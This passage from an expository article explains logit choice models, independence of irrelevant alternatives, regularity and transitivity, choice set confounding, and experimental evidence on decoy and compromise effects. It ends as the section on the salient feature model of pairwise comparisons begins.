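# Learning context-dependent preferences from choice data, and how choice set assignment can mislead the models

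## Choice data, the logit model and the assumptions it makes

Discrete choice models describe statistically how people pick one option from a finite set, such as a way of getting to work, a hotel, a snack or the better of two answers. Economists, psychologists and transport planners have used them for decades, and engineers now fit them to logs from shops, search engines and recommender systems. The standard models give each option a fixed value for a given person. Newer machine-learning models drop this assumption and let a person's preference between two options depend on what else is on offer. These models often predict choices better, but their success is hard to interpret because, in much of the data, a website or the person's own circumstances had already narrowed the options to ones that suited that person. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete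 Choice*, showed that such narrowing can produce the same patterns in the data as a real dependence on context.

### What a record of choices contains

Suppose a commuter, Ana, owns no car and lives two miles from her office. She can take the bus, cycle or walk, and on the day of a travel survey she takes the bus. Ana is the chooser, the three ways of travelling are her choice set (economists also say "menu"), and the bus is her choice. A dataset is a long list of records like this, each with a chooser, a choice set and a choice.

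Tomlinson and colleagues divide the process that produces each record into three steps. A chooser $a$ arrives with probability $\Pr(a)$, faces the choice set $C$ with probability $\Pr(C \mid a)$, and picks option $i$ with probability $\Pr(i \mid a, C)$. Most analyses model only the last step. Many datasets also omit the chooser and record only the choice set and the choice. Others include facts about the chooser, such as age, car ownership or the size of a travelling party, which statisticians call chooser covariates.

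### From noisy utilities to the logit

People do not choose consistently. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) points out that diners who see the same menu on two visits often order different dishes. A useful model therefore has to give probabilities. The usual approach is a random utility model, which assumes that option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$, that the chooser perceives $u_i$ plus random noise, and that she takes the option with the highest total.

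The logit adds one assumption about the noise: the terms are independent of one another, and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $\varepsilon$ is $e^{-e^{-\varepsilon}}$. The choice probabilities then follow in a few lines. Fix the noise of option $i$ at $\varepsilon$. A rival $j$ loses to $i$ if its own noise falls below $u_i - u_j + \varepsilon$, which happens with probability $\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon} e^{u_j - u_i})$. Since the noise terms are independent, the probability that every rival loses is the product of these expressions. Multiplying by the density of $\varepsilon$ and integrating over all its values gives

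$$P(i \mid C) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp\Big(-e^{-\varepsilon} \sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j - u_i}\Big)\, d\varepsilon .$$

With $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $S$ for the sum, this is the integral of $e^{-tS}$ from zero to infinity, which equals $1/S$. Hence

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j}} .$$

A train with utility $\log 2$ and two buses with utility 0 have exponentials of 2, 1 and 1, so the train gets half of the choices and each bus a quarter. Adding the same amount to all three utilities does not change these shares. Only differences in utility matter, so a logit over $n$ options has $n-1$ free parameters.

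A model that fits a separate utility for every option cannot predict how often people will choose a new one. The conditional logit, which Daniel McFadden proposed in the 1970s, instead computes utilities from features as $u_i = \theta^\top y_i$, where $y_i$ is the vector of option $i$'s features and $\theta$ contains a weight for each feature. Suppose each unit of cost subtracts 0.5 from utility and each minute of travel subtracts 0.05. A bus that costs 2 and takes 40 minutes has utility −3, and a car trip that costs 6 and takes 20 minutes has utility −4, so the model predicts that travelers choose the bus 73% of the time. If the city plans a tram that costs 3 and takes 20 minutes, its utility is −2.5, and the model predicts that 55% will choose the tram, 33% the bus and 12% the car.

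When the choice set has only two members, the logit reduces to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}} .$$

With two options, the logit model is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It is also ordinary logistic regression, as Rodríguez notes in *The Conditional Logit Model*. Data on pairs are common enough to have their own literature. Their sources include psychology, chess, sports and the human feedback that developers use to train AI systems, according to Toyoda (2026) in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*.

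### Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and regularity

Divide one logit probability by another and the denominators cancel. What remains is $e^{u_i - u_j}$, in which no third option appears. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities is therefore the same in every choice set that contains both, a property with the name independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA:

$$\frac{P(i \mid C)}{P(j \mid C)} = \frac{P(i \mid C')}{P(j \mid C')} .$$

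Conversely, R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959 that a logit with suitable utilities can generate any behaviour that satisfies IIA, as *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023) recounts. Assuming a logit is therefore equivalent to assuming IIA.

IIA is a strong assumption that lets an analyst use choices from one set to infer how people would choose from another. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) gives the example of three options that people choose with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Under IIA, these probabilities determine how people would choose from each pair. They would choose the first option over either of the others eight times in nine, and would split evenly between the other two. Without IIA, an analyst can infer nothing certain about the pairs from choices among all three.

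The standard objection to the logit is an example about buses, which Rodríguez gives with the utilities used above. Half of all travellers take the train, a quarter take the red bus and a quarter take the blue bus, and bus riders don't care about the colour. If the city withdraws the blue bus, its passengers would surely move to the red one, leaving an even split between train and bus. But the logit must keep the ratio of train to red bus riders at two to one, so it predicts that two thirds of the displaced passengers switch to the train, raising its share from 50% to 67%.

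Regularity, a weaker rule than IIA, requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. In the bus example, the train and red bus could start with 50% each, and adding the blue bus could leave the train with 50% and each bus with 25%. The ratio of train to red bus would change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Regularity would still hold because neither existing option's share has risen. If the train's share had risen to 55%, regularity would have failed too.

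Every random utility model satisfies regularity, as *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) notes. If the perceived value of each option does not depend on the choice set, a new option can only take choices from the existing ones. A violation of regularity is therefore much stronger evidence of something unusual than a violation of IIA. One possible cause is a context effect, in which the other options in the choice set change a chooser's relative preferences. Psychologists have described several context effects, including the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

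### Transitivity when choices are random

IIA and regularity compare choice sets of different make-up. With data on pairs alone, the natural check is whether the pairs fit together into a ranking. Suppose people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, sets out three conditions on the remaining pair:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: people choose A over C at least half the time.
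- Moderate stochastic transitivity: the share for A over C exceeds the smaller of the other two shares, or all three are equal.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: the share for A over C is at least as large as the larger of the other two.

In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's in 84% of cases, M&M's over fruit snacks in 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks in 61%. The last figure satisfies the weak condition because it is above 50%, and the moderate condition because it is above 58%, but it fails the strong condition because it is far below 84%.

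The Bradley-Terry-Luce model implies the strong condition, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the two smaller gaps. From the first two snack figures, the model would predict an 88% chance of choosing KitKat over fruit snacks. Even the weak condition sometimes fails in practice. Toyoda cites reports of intransitive patterns from psychology and from competitive video games.

### The universal logit

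The universal logit keeps the logit's exponential formula but gives each option a separate utility in every choice set, $u_i(C)$ instead of $u_i$. It can therefore express almost any pattern of choice probabilities, including patterns that violate IIA, regularity and transitivity.

The universal logit has $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ free parameters for $n$ options, by Seshadri and colleagues' count, against $n-1$ for the logit. Ten options need 4,097 parameters instead of 9, and twenty need more than nine million. The parameters for one choice set also carry no information about another, so an analyst would have to observe choices from every possible set. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, found it hard to give the model any economic meaning beyond that of a flexible approximation. In practice, it serves as an outer limit for the context-dependent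 models of machine learning, which are more flexible than the logit but less flexible than the universal logit.

### One person's violation and a crowd's

All the percentages so far could describe one person choosing many times or many people each choosing once. The difference matters because a group's combined choices can break rules that each member's choices obey.

The mixed logit describes such a group. It divides the population into $K$ types, where type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ and follows its own logit with utilities $u_i^{(k)}$:

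$$P(i \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \frac{e^{u_i^{(k)}}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{u_j^{(k)}}} .$$

An appendix to *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) illustrates the effect with two equal groups. Members of one group choose a and b in the ratio 2:3 and have no interest in c. Members of the other choose a and b in the ratio 9:1 but mostly choose c when it is available. The appendix compares two sets of three options, but adding c to a set of only a and b is a simpler way to show the effect with the same groups.

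| | a, without c | b, without c | a, with c | b, with c | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Second group | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.45 |

Within each group, the ratio of a to b stays exactly the same when c is added. In the combined figures, a leads b by 65 to 35 without c, but b leads a with c included. This happens because c draws away the people who liked a, though an analyst who saw only the bottom row might conclude that c makes b more attractive.

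Both combined shares fell, however, as they must in a mixed logit. Within each type, a new option adds a positive term to the denominator and so lowers the probability of every existing option. The combined probability is an average of the types' probabilities with weights $\pi_k$, so it falls when all those probabilities fall. A mixed logit can therefore break IIA but never regularity. This argument requires the weights to stay the same, which means that the same mix of people must face both choice sets.

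Transitivity, like IIA, can fail for a population even when every individual has a consistent ranking. Si uses the classic case of three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Si shows that four groups with fixed rankings can also reproduce all three percentages in the snack data: 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39% rank fruit snacks first and split into two groups over the chocolates, and 3% rank fruit snacks between the two chocolates.

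Differences between people cannot explain every violation of strong stochastic transitivity, however. Suppose A is chosen over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at least 80% of people must rank A above B and B above C. Those people also rank A above C, so A should be chosen over C at least 80% of the time. Si proves that the pattern remains impossible when individuals choose with noise, as long as each one satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A single person who finds A and C hard to compare could produce it. Aggregate data can therefore sometimes distinguish differences between people from difficulty in comparing options, but differences between people were enough to explain the violations in both experiments that Si reanalysed, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images.

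### The names of the models

The abbreviation "MNL", for multinomial logit, has different meanings in these papers. Seshadri and colleagues use it for the plain logit, Tomlinson and Benson for the conditional logit, and Hausman and McFadden for a model whose variables may describe the options, the chooser or both. Tomlinson and colleagues follow a convention in which a "conditional" logit uses features of the options and a "multinomial" logit uses covariates of the chooser. In the table, $x_a$ stands for the covariates of chooser $a$, and $\gamma_i$ for the weights that link them to option $i$.

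| Model | Utility of option i | IIA for one chooser | IIA for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $u_i$ | yes | yes |
| Conditional logit | $\theta^\top y_i$ | yes | yes |
| Multinomial logit | $u_i + x_a^\top \gamma_i$ | yes | not in general |
| Mixed logit | $u_i^{(k)}$ for type $k$ | yes | not in general |
| Universal logit | $u_i(C)$ | not in general | not in general |

The multinomial logit and the mixed logit both allow tastes to differ between people. In the multinomial logit, the differences depend on recorded facts about the chooser, while in the mixed logit they depend on unrecorded types that have to be inferred. Some authors also use the term "random coefficients logit", which *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* reserves for mixtures in which every type's utility is a weighted sum of features.

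### Fitting a model and testing it

Analysts usually fit these models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for each recorded choice, and its logarithm is easier to work with. If 70 of 100 commuters take the bus and 30 drive, the likelihood is $p^{70}(1-p)^{30}$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the bus. It peaks at $p = 0.7$, which in the logit model corresponds to a utility gap of 0.85 in favour of the bus.

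A larger model always fits at least as well as a smaller one nested in it, so a better fit alone is weak evidence for the larger model. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. *Approximate Generalized Extreme Value Models of Discrete Choice* (Small, 1988) gives the test statistic as twice the gain in log-likelihood. In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. For the commuters, a free $p$ improves on a fixed $p = 0.5$ by 8.2 units of log-likelihood, so the statistic is 16.5, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With 7 of 10 commuters on the bus, the proportions would be the same but the statistic would be only 1.65, too low to reject $p = 0.5$.

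The large-sample rule fails when the bigger model has too many parameters for the data. Seshadri and colleagues found in simulations that a test of the logit against the universal logit rejects IIA far too often when IIA is true. A test may also fail to detect a real violation of IIA because there is too little data, a point Toyoda makes about transitivity.

A test can also reject the logit model for more than one reason. Hausman and McFadden tested IIA on 1,408 American households that owned an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or none. Under IIA, dropping the households without a dryer should leave the estimated weights roughly unchanged. Instead, the weight on operating cost almost tripled, and the test rejected the model beyond the 99% level. They cautioned that the fault might lie with IIA, their choice of explanatory variables, or both.

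Machine-learning researchers rely more on held-out prediction. They fit the model to one part of the data and score its predictions on the rest, which penalises a model that has merely memorised noise. Both parts normally come from the same process, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will predict choices under new conditions. Forecasting demand for an option that does not exist yet is a harder test. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalls that his team predicted that BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people would be to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus.

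### Confounders and random assignment

Suppose a school finds that pupils with a private tutor average 55 in mathematics and pupils without one average 65. Parents tend to hire tutors for children who are already struggling and would have scored low anyway, so the gap does not show that tutors do harm. The earlier difficulty is a confounder because it influences both who gets a tutor and how pupils score, which distorts the comparison between the two groups.

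If the school instead assigned tutors by coin toss, struggling and confident pupils would be split about equally between the two groups, and any sizeable difference in later scores would be due to the tutors. Without a coin toss, the school could compare pupils who had the same marks beforehand, but this works only if those marks reflect everything that influenced the parents' decisions.

In choice data, Tomlinson and colleagues treat the choice set as the counterpart of the tutor. Ana couldn't choose to drive because she owns no car, which may also be related to how she feels about buses and bicycles. When people face different choice sets for reasons related to their tastes, comparisons between those sets suffer from choice set confounding.

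## What experiments show about context effects

Researchers can test whether the other options in a choice set change people's preferences by deciding who sees which set. Marketing researchers and psychologists have run such experiments for decades, usually with two or three products that differ on two attributes. They have described three main effects, of which the attraction effect is the best known and most disputed.

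### Attraction, compromise and similarity

*The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, a 2021 review by Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, uses the example of road bikes that differ only in weight and price. Suppose bike A weighs 7 kg and costs $2,000, and bike B weighs 9 kg and costs $1,200. Adding any one of the bikes in the table as a third option should shift choices from A towards B, but for a different reason in each case.

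| Effect | Third bike | How it compares | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 10 kg, $1,300 | worse than B on both attributes, but cheaper than A | B looks better and gains buyers from A |
| Compromise | 11 kg, $400 | more extreme than B | B becomes the middle option and gains relative to A |
| Similarity | 7.2 kg, $1,950 | almost the same as A | the new bike takes most of its buyers from A |

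One option dominates another if it is better on at least one attribute and no worse on the rest. B dominates the 10 kg bike and A does not, which is why the attraction effect is also called asymmetric dominance. Researchers call the added option the decoy. The target is the option the decoy is expected to help, and the competitor is the remaining option.

All three effects violate IIA, because the ratio of A to B changes when the third bike is added, but they differ in whether they violate regularity. Hardly anyone buys a dominated decoy, so the target's gain has to come from the competitor. If the shares go from 50% each to 40% for A, 59% for B and 1% for the decoy, B's share has risen, which violates regularity. A compromise decoy attracts buyers of its own, so the shares might instead become 30% for A, 45% for B and 25% for the new bike. That violates IIA but not regularity. The compromise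 effect violates regularity only if B's share rises. The similarity effect normally doesn't violate regularity, as when the blue bus takes its riders from the red one.

### The first attraction experiment

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto set out to violate regularity, which had held in earlier tests. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets. In one beer problem, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, while the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The decoy also cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40.

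The main test compared the target's share with and without a decoy, using matched groups of students who saw decoys in different positions. The decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share, for example, rose from 44% to 66%. The decoys attracted about 2% of choices.

Huber and colleagues also retested 93 of the students two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases, and in 69 of these they had preferred the target when the decoy was present. The effect is small, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers. But the same students gave both sets of answers, so differences between people cannot explain it.

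The decoy's effect depended on its position. A beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40 widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which may make the target's 20-point disadvantage look smaller. Decoys of this kind added 13 percentage points to the target's share. A beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50 adds a price between the two existing ones, which may draw attention to price, where the target is strong. These decoys added only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the wider range does not fully explain the effect, because decoys that widened it much further did no better than those that widened it moderately.

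### Simonson's compromise experiment

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option that is easiest to justify. A dominated decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, which is clearly better than the decoy. Simonson reasoned that a middle option should benefit too, because it combines both attributes and is a safe choice for someone who does not know which attribute matters more.

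One experiment tested whether options gain share from being in the middle by giving different versions of each choice set to different groups of marketing students, 372 in all. In one problem, students could choose a $350 television with a picture quality of 85, a $299 television with a quality of 80, or a third television that varied by group. When the third was a better television at $503, the $350 television was the middle option, and 51% chose it while 23% chose the $299 one. When the third was a worse television at $146, the $299 television was in the middle, and 48% chose it while 43% chose the $350 one. The ratio of the $350 television's share to the $299 television's share fell from 2.2 to 0.9, which clearly violates IIA. Across five product categories, options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle, and the gain was statistically significant in nine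 of eleven cases.

A new option can also take buyers away from similar options, which complicates the comparison. Simonson avoided this in some problems by describing a third option that the students could not choose. In both versions of one problem, students chose between the same two calculator batteries, one with a life of 12 hours and a 2% risk of corrosion, the other with 14 hours and 4%. The first got 66% of choices when the unavailable battery had a life of 10 hours and no risk, but only 40% when the unavailable one had 16 hours and 6%.

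The same experiment reproduced the attraction effect. A $1.90 beer got 31% of choices with no decoy, 43% with a decoy that it dominated, and 19% with a decoy that its competitor dominated. Simonson summarised the results with a logit that included indicators for whether an option dominates another and whether it lies in the middle. Among students who expected their answers to stay confidential, dominating another option multiplied an option's odds of being chosen over an otherwise equal rival by 3.2, and being in the middle multiplied them by 1.9.

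The evidence for Simonson's explanation was mixed. He told some students that the class would evaluate their choices, which should have made reasons more important. The attraction effect was stronger among these students, but the compromise effect was hardly any stronger.

### Changing the weights on attributes

Amos Tversky and Simonson turned these findings into a formal model in their 1993 article *Context-Dependent Preferences*. It splits the value of an option into two parts, one for the background context and one for the local context. Schematically,

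$$V(x \mid S) = \sum_i w_i(H)\, v_i(x) + \sum_{y \in S,\, y \neq x} c(x, y),$$

where $S$ is the current choice set, $H$ is the background of options met earlier, $v_i(x)$ is the value of attribute $i$ of option $x$, and $c(x,y)$ is the result of comparing $x$ with $y$.

The background changes the weights $w_i$. Bike A costs $400 more than bike B for each kilogram saved. A shopper who has just seen bikes on which each kilogram saved cost $1,000 may see this as a bargain and give more weight to lightness. The local context works through pairwise comparisons. Bike B is both lighter and cheaper than the 10 kg decoy, while bike A is lighter but more expensive, so the decoy helps B more.

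Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, object to models, including Tversky and Simonson's, that rely on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Such models favour middle options, which avoid a large loss on any attribute, yet consumers often choose extreme ones. Their own model assumes that people put too much weight on whatever stands out.

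### Salience theory

In salience theory, an attribute stands out for a good when it lies far from its average in the choice set. Bordalo and colleagues measure the salience of a value $x$ against the average $\bar{x}$ as

$$\sigma(x, \bar{x}) = \frac{|x - \bar{x}|}{|x| + |\bar{x}|} .$$

The numerator makes a value more salient the further it is from the average. The denominator makes a given difference less salient when all values are large, so a $10 price difference is more noticeable between two cheap goods than between two expensive ones.

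The consumer then ranks each good's attributes by salience and adjusts their weights. If $\theta_i$ is the undistorted weight of attribute $i$ and $r_i$ is its rank, with 1 for the most salient, the new weight is

$$\hat{\theta}_i = \frac{\theta_i\, \delta^{r_i}}{\sum_j \theta_j\, \delta^{r_j}} .$$

The parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no distortion, and as it approaches 0 the consumer considers only the most salient attribute. (The salient feature model of pairwise comparisons has a related top-$t$ selection rule, which keeps only the $t$ features that stand out most.)

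Bordalo and colleagues illustrate the theory with two wines. A French wine has a quality of 30 and costs $20 in a shop, and an Australian wine has a quality of 20 and costs $10. A restaurant charges $40 more for each. A consumer who always weights quality and price equally is indifferent between the wines in both places, because the French wine is always 10 units better and $10 more expensive. The table shows what happens with $\delta = 0.5$, which gives the more salient attribute a weight of two thirds and the other one third.

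| | Quality | Price | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, French | 30 | $20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −3.3 |
| Shop, Australian | 20 | $10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Restaurant, French | 30 | $60 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Restaurant, Australian | 20 | $50 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −3.3 |

The consumer buys the Australian wine in the shop, where price is more salient for both wines, and orders the French one in the restaurant, where quality is more salient.

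The same arithmetic yields a decoy effect. Suppose the shop adds a wine with a quality of 31 for $30. The average price is now $20, the same as the French wine's, so that wine's quality stands out instead of its price. The French wine's value rises to 13.3, against 0 for the Australian wine and −9.7 for the new one. A customer who would have bought the Australian wine now buys the French one because the shop added a wine she does not want. Bordalo and colleagues describe a similar result with toasters. Most people choose a $20 toaster over a somewhat better one at $30, but many switch to the $30 toaster when the set also includes a marginally better one at $50.

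Bordalo and colleagues designed the theory to explain known findings of this kind, so explaining them is only limited evidence for it. Because the theory ranks attributes, values also jump when the ranking changes, and in rare cases a consumer could prefer a dominated good. A version with continuous weights avoids this under general conditions.

### Failures with realistic products

In most experiments that found an attraction effect, participants compared numbers in a table. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested whether the effect also occurs when people can see or taste the options. They ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants randomly assigned to a set with or without a decoy. The products included drinks to taste and hotel rooms shown in photographs. None of the studies produced an attraction effect. In one, participants tasted cherry and grape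 Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape drink lowered the share choosing ordinary grape from 53% to 39%. Frederick and colleagues call such a reversal a repulsion effect, though this one fell just short of statistical significance.

They then kept the options the same and varied only how they presented one attribute. For gambles, participants saw the probability of winning either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they saw picture quality either as a rating or as a sample image.

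| Experiment | Participants | Target's share without and with decoy, numbers | Target's share without and with decoy, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles for about $200 or $500 | 507 | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| Gambles for about $10 or $30 | 791 | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

A larger online version of the television study, with 4,033 respondents, again found an attraction effect with numbers and none with pictures, but it did not reproduce the repulsion effect. The results warrant some caution because many respondents chose the decoy, and Frederick and colleagues had to adjust for people who seemed to be answering at random.

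One explanation is that people can calculate rates of exchange from numbers but not from a photograph or the taste of grape. Frederick and colleagues give the example of three cars that get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first two cars and $7,000 between the last two, which makes the middle car look like good value.

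Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar conclusion from 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 product classes and 73 choice sets containing decoys. Only 11 attempts gave a reliable effect, significantly fewer than Yang and Lynn expected from the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect much smaller.

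### The reply and later tests

Liu and Trueblood's *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* cites a 2014 reply by Huber, Payne and Puto for the idea that people with settled preferences rely less on comparisons within the choice set. For example, someone who already knows she prefers cherry to grape has little reason to be swayed by a weak grape drink. The original 1982 article also warned that the effect might shrink when dominance is hard to recognise.

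Liu and Trueblood tested the role of settled preferences by having online workers choose among real counting jobs, such as counting shapes on four screens of 12 objects or two screens of 24. In some blocks, the workers then had to do the job they had chosen. Of the 199 people who completed the first experiment, Liu and Trueblood analysed data from the 159 who had counted accurately enough. Context effects persisted even after the workers had tried the jobs, but in the opposite direction from usual, with decoys reducing the target's share.

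Whether options are presented as numbers or pictures does not fully predict the attraction effect. Spektor and colleagues point to several studies that found robust attraction effects without numbers, while Liu and Trueblood described jobs in numbers and found the effect reversed. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) says it is unclear why the attraction effect appears only in some domains. According to *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, researchers have seen repulsion effects mostly in judgments of size, such as comparisons of rectangles, and only recently in choices based on preference.

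Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), offer a simpler explanation of the conflicting results for judgments of size, where participants pick the largest of several shapes. They conclude from four experiments and a reanalysis of older data that the results depend on whether the target actually dominated the decoy.

The layout of a page can affect choices as much as its content. Spektor and colleagues review studies that presented the same table of options and attributes in two ways. With one option per row, participants showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. With one option per column, they showed a similarity effect, a weak or absent attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. A model that receives only the attribute values would make the same prediction for both layouts.

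### Choosing an option and naming a price

Another set of 22 studies varied how people expressed their preferences. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than ...* proposes that people who name a price think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so the options in front of them have less influence. Three of the studies, with about 400 participants each, tested this on the attraction effect.

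In the first study, participants chose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. Adding a decoy, a one-star restaurant also 15 minutes away, raised the share who chose the four-star restaurant from 33% to 63%. Other participants said how much they would pay for dinner at each restaurant. Only 2% would pay more for the four-star restaurant than for the five-star one without the decoy, and 6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second restaurant study, adding a decoy raised the share who chose the target, the restaurant the decoy was meant to favor, from 30% to 52%, but the share who would pay more for the target rose only from 91% to 92%.

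The restaurant results probably exaggerate the contrast. When over 90% of people already agree on which dinner is worth more, a decoy can do little to raise that share. The third study, on apartments, is more informative because people's prices agreed less about which option was worth more. Among participants who rated how likely they were to choose each apartment, the share favouring the target rose from 52% to 73% with a decoy. Among those who named a rent, the share fell from 81% to 77%, a change that could again be due to chance. All three studies described the options with numbers and found a large attraction effect on choices, consistent with the numerical conditions of Frederick and colleagues.

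### What random assignment makes possible

Frederick and colleagues assigned participants to choice sets at random, as in the apartment study, so any difference between the groups' choices beyond chance must come from the choice sets.

A regularity violation is stronger evidence of context effects in individuals than an IIA violation. A mix of people with fixed preferences can violate IIA but not regularity, as long as the same mix faces both choice sets, which random assignment ensures. So when adding a decoy raised a gamble's share from 14% to 28%, the decoy must have changed how at least some people evaluated the gambles.

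A similarity effect does not support the same conclusion, even in a randomised experiment. A mix of commuters who always prefer trains and commuters who always prefer buses would produce it without anyone's preferences changing. Spektor and colleagues still count it as a context effect because they define the term by changes in choices, not in preferences. Fixed tastes could in principle produce a compromise effect too, because the middle option's share would rise relative to its rival's if the new option mainly attracted the rival's buyers. Simonson's battery experiment avoids this ambiguity because nobody could buy the option he added.

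Records from shops and websites lack this protection. Suppose an online wine shop shows the $30 bottle only to customers who have bought expensive wine before. The $20 bottle may then have a larger share of sales on pages with the $30 bottle than on pages without it, even if the $30 bottle influences nobody. This would look like a violation of regularity, but the difference comes from who saw which page. To avoid this problem, Huber and colleagues suggested that a retailer add decoys to a sample of its mail-order catalogues and compare the orders.

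## The salient feature model of pairwise comparisons

The two options in a pair can affect how people compare them, even though there is no third option to act as a decoy. Someone choosing between two flats may think mainly about rent if the rents are far apart, and mainly about location if the rents are similar. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) turns this idea into a statistical model for pairwise comparison data. The model assumes that people compare two items only on the features that stand out between them. Salience theory, by contrast, keeps every feature but gives the less noticeable ones less weight.

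### How the model works

Each item $i$ has $d$ features, which the analyst knows, and $y_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$. A weight $\theta_k$ gives the importance of feature $k$. The weights are unknown and are the same for every pair and every person. A selection function $\tau$, which the analyst has to specify in advance, takes a pair of items and returns the features that people use to compare them.

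The model keeps the logistic formula for pairs but adds up the utility gap over the selected features only:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} \theta_k\,(y_{ik} - y_{jk})\Big)} .$$

If $\tau$ always returns every feature, the model is the conditional logit for two options. Bower and Balzano also assume that the items have a true ranking, given by sorting them by $\sum_k \theta_k y_{ik}$, which uses all the features. People would produce this ranking, apart from noise, if they could consider all the items at once.

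For $\tau$, Bower and Balzano propose the top-$t$ rule, which keeps the $t$ features with the largest variance between the two items. The variance of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is $(a-b)^2/4$, so these are the features on which the items differ most. The rule does not use the weights, so it may select a feature that hardly anyone cares about. It also depends on the units, since a difference of 2 metres becomes a difference of 200 in centimetres. They deal with this dependence on units by rescaling every feature to have the same spread.

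### A cycle from fixed weights

Suppose three flats are scored on size, location and affordability, with flat C at zero on each scale. Flat A scores (1, 1, −2), so it is slightly larger and better located than C but much more expensive. Flat B scores (−1, 2, −1). The weights are 1.3 for size, 1.2 for location and 1 for affordability. When all three features count, A has a utility of 0.5, B of 0.1 and C of 0, so the true ranking is A, B, C.

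Under the top-1 rule, people compare each pair on a single feature.

| Pair | Differences in size, location, affordability | Feature used | Utility gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2, −1, −1 | size | 2.6 | A, 93% |
| B and C | −1, 2, −1 | location | 2.4 | B, 92% |
| A and C | 1, 1, −2 | affordability | −2.0 | C, 88% |

People choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which violates even weak stochastic transitivity. This cycle arises because each pair draws attention to a different feature, even though the weights stay the same.

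A mix of people with fixed rankings could not produce this pattern. Any ranking of the three flats is consistent with at most two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so the shares of people who agree with each statement can add up to at most 200%, but here they add up to 273%. If the same population answered all three questions, some people must have compared the flats differently in different pairs.

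### Fitting the weights

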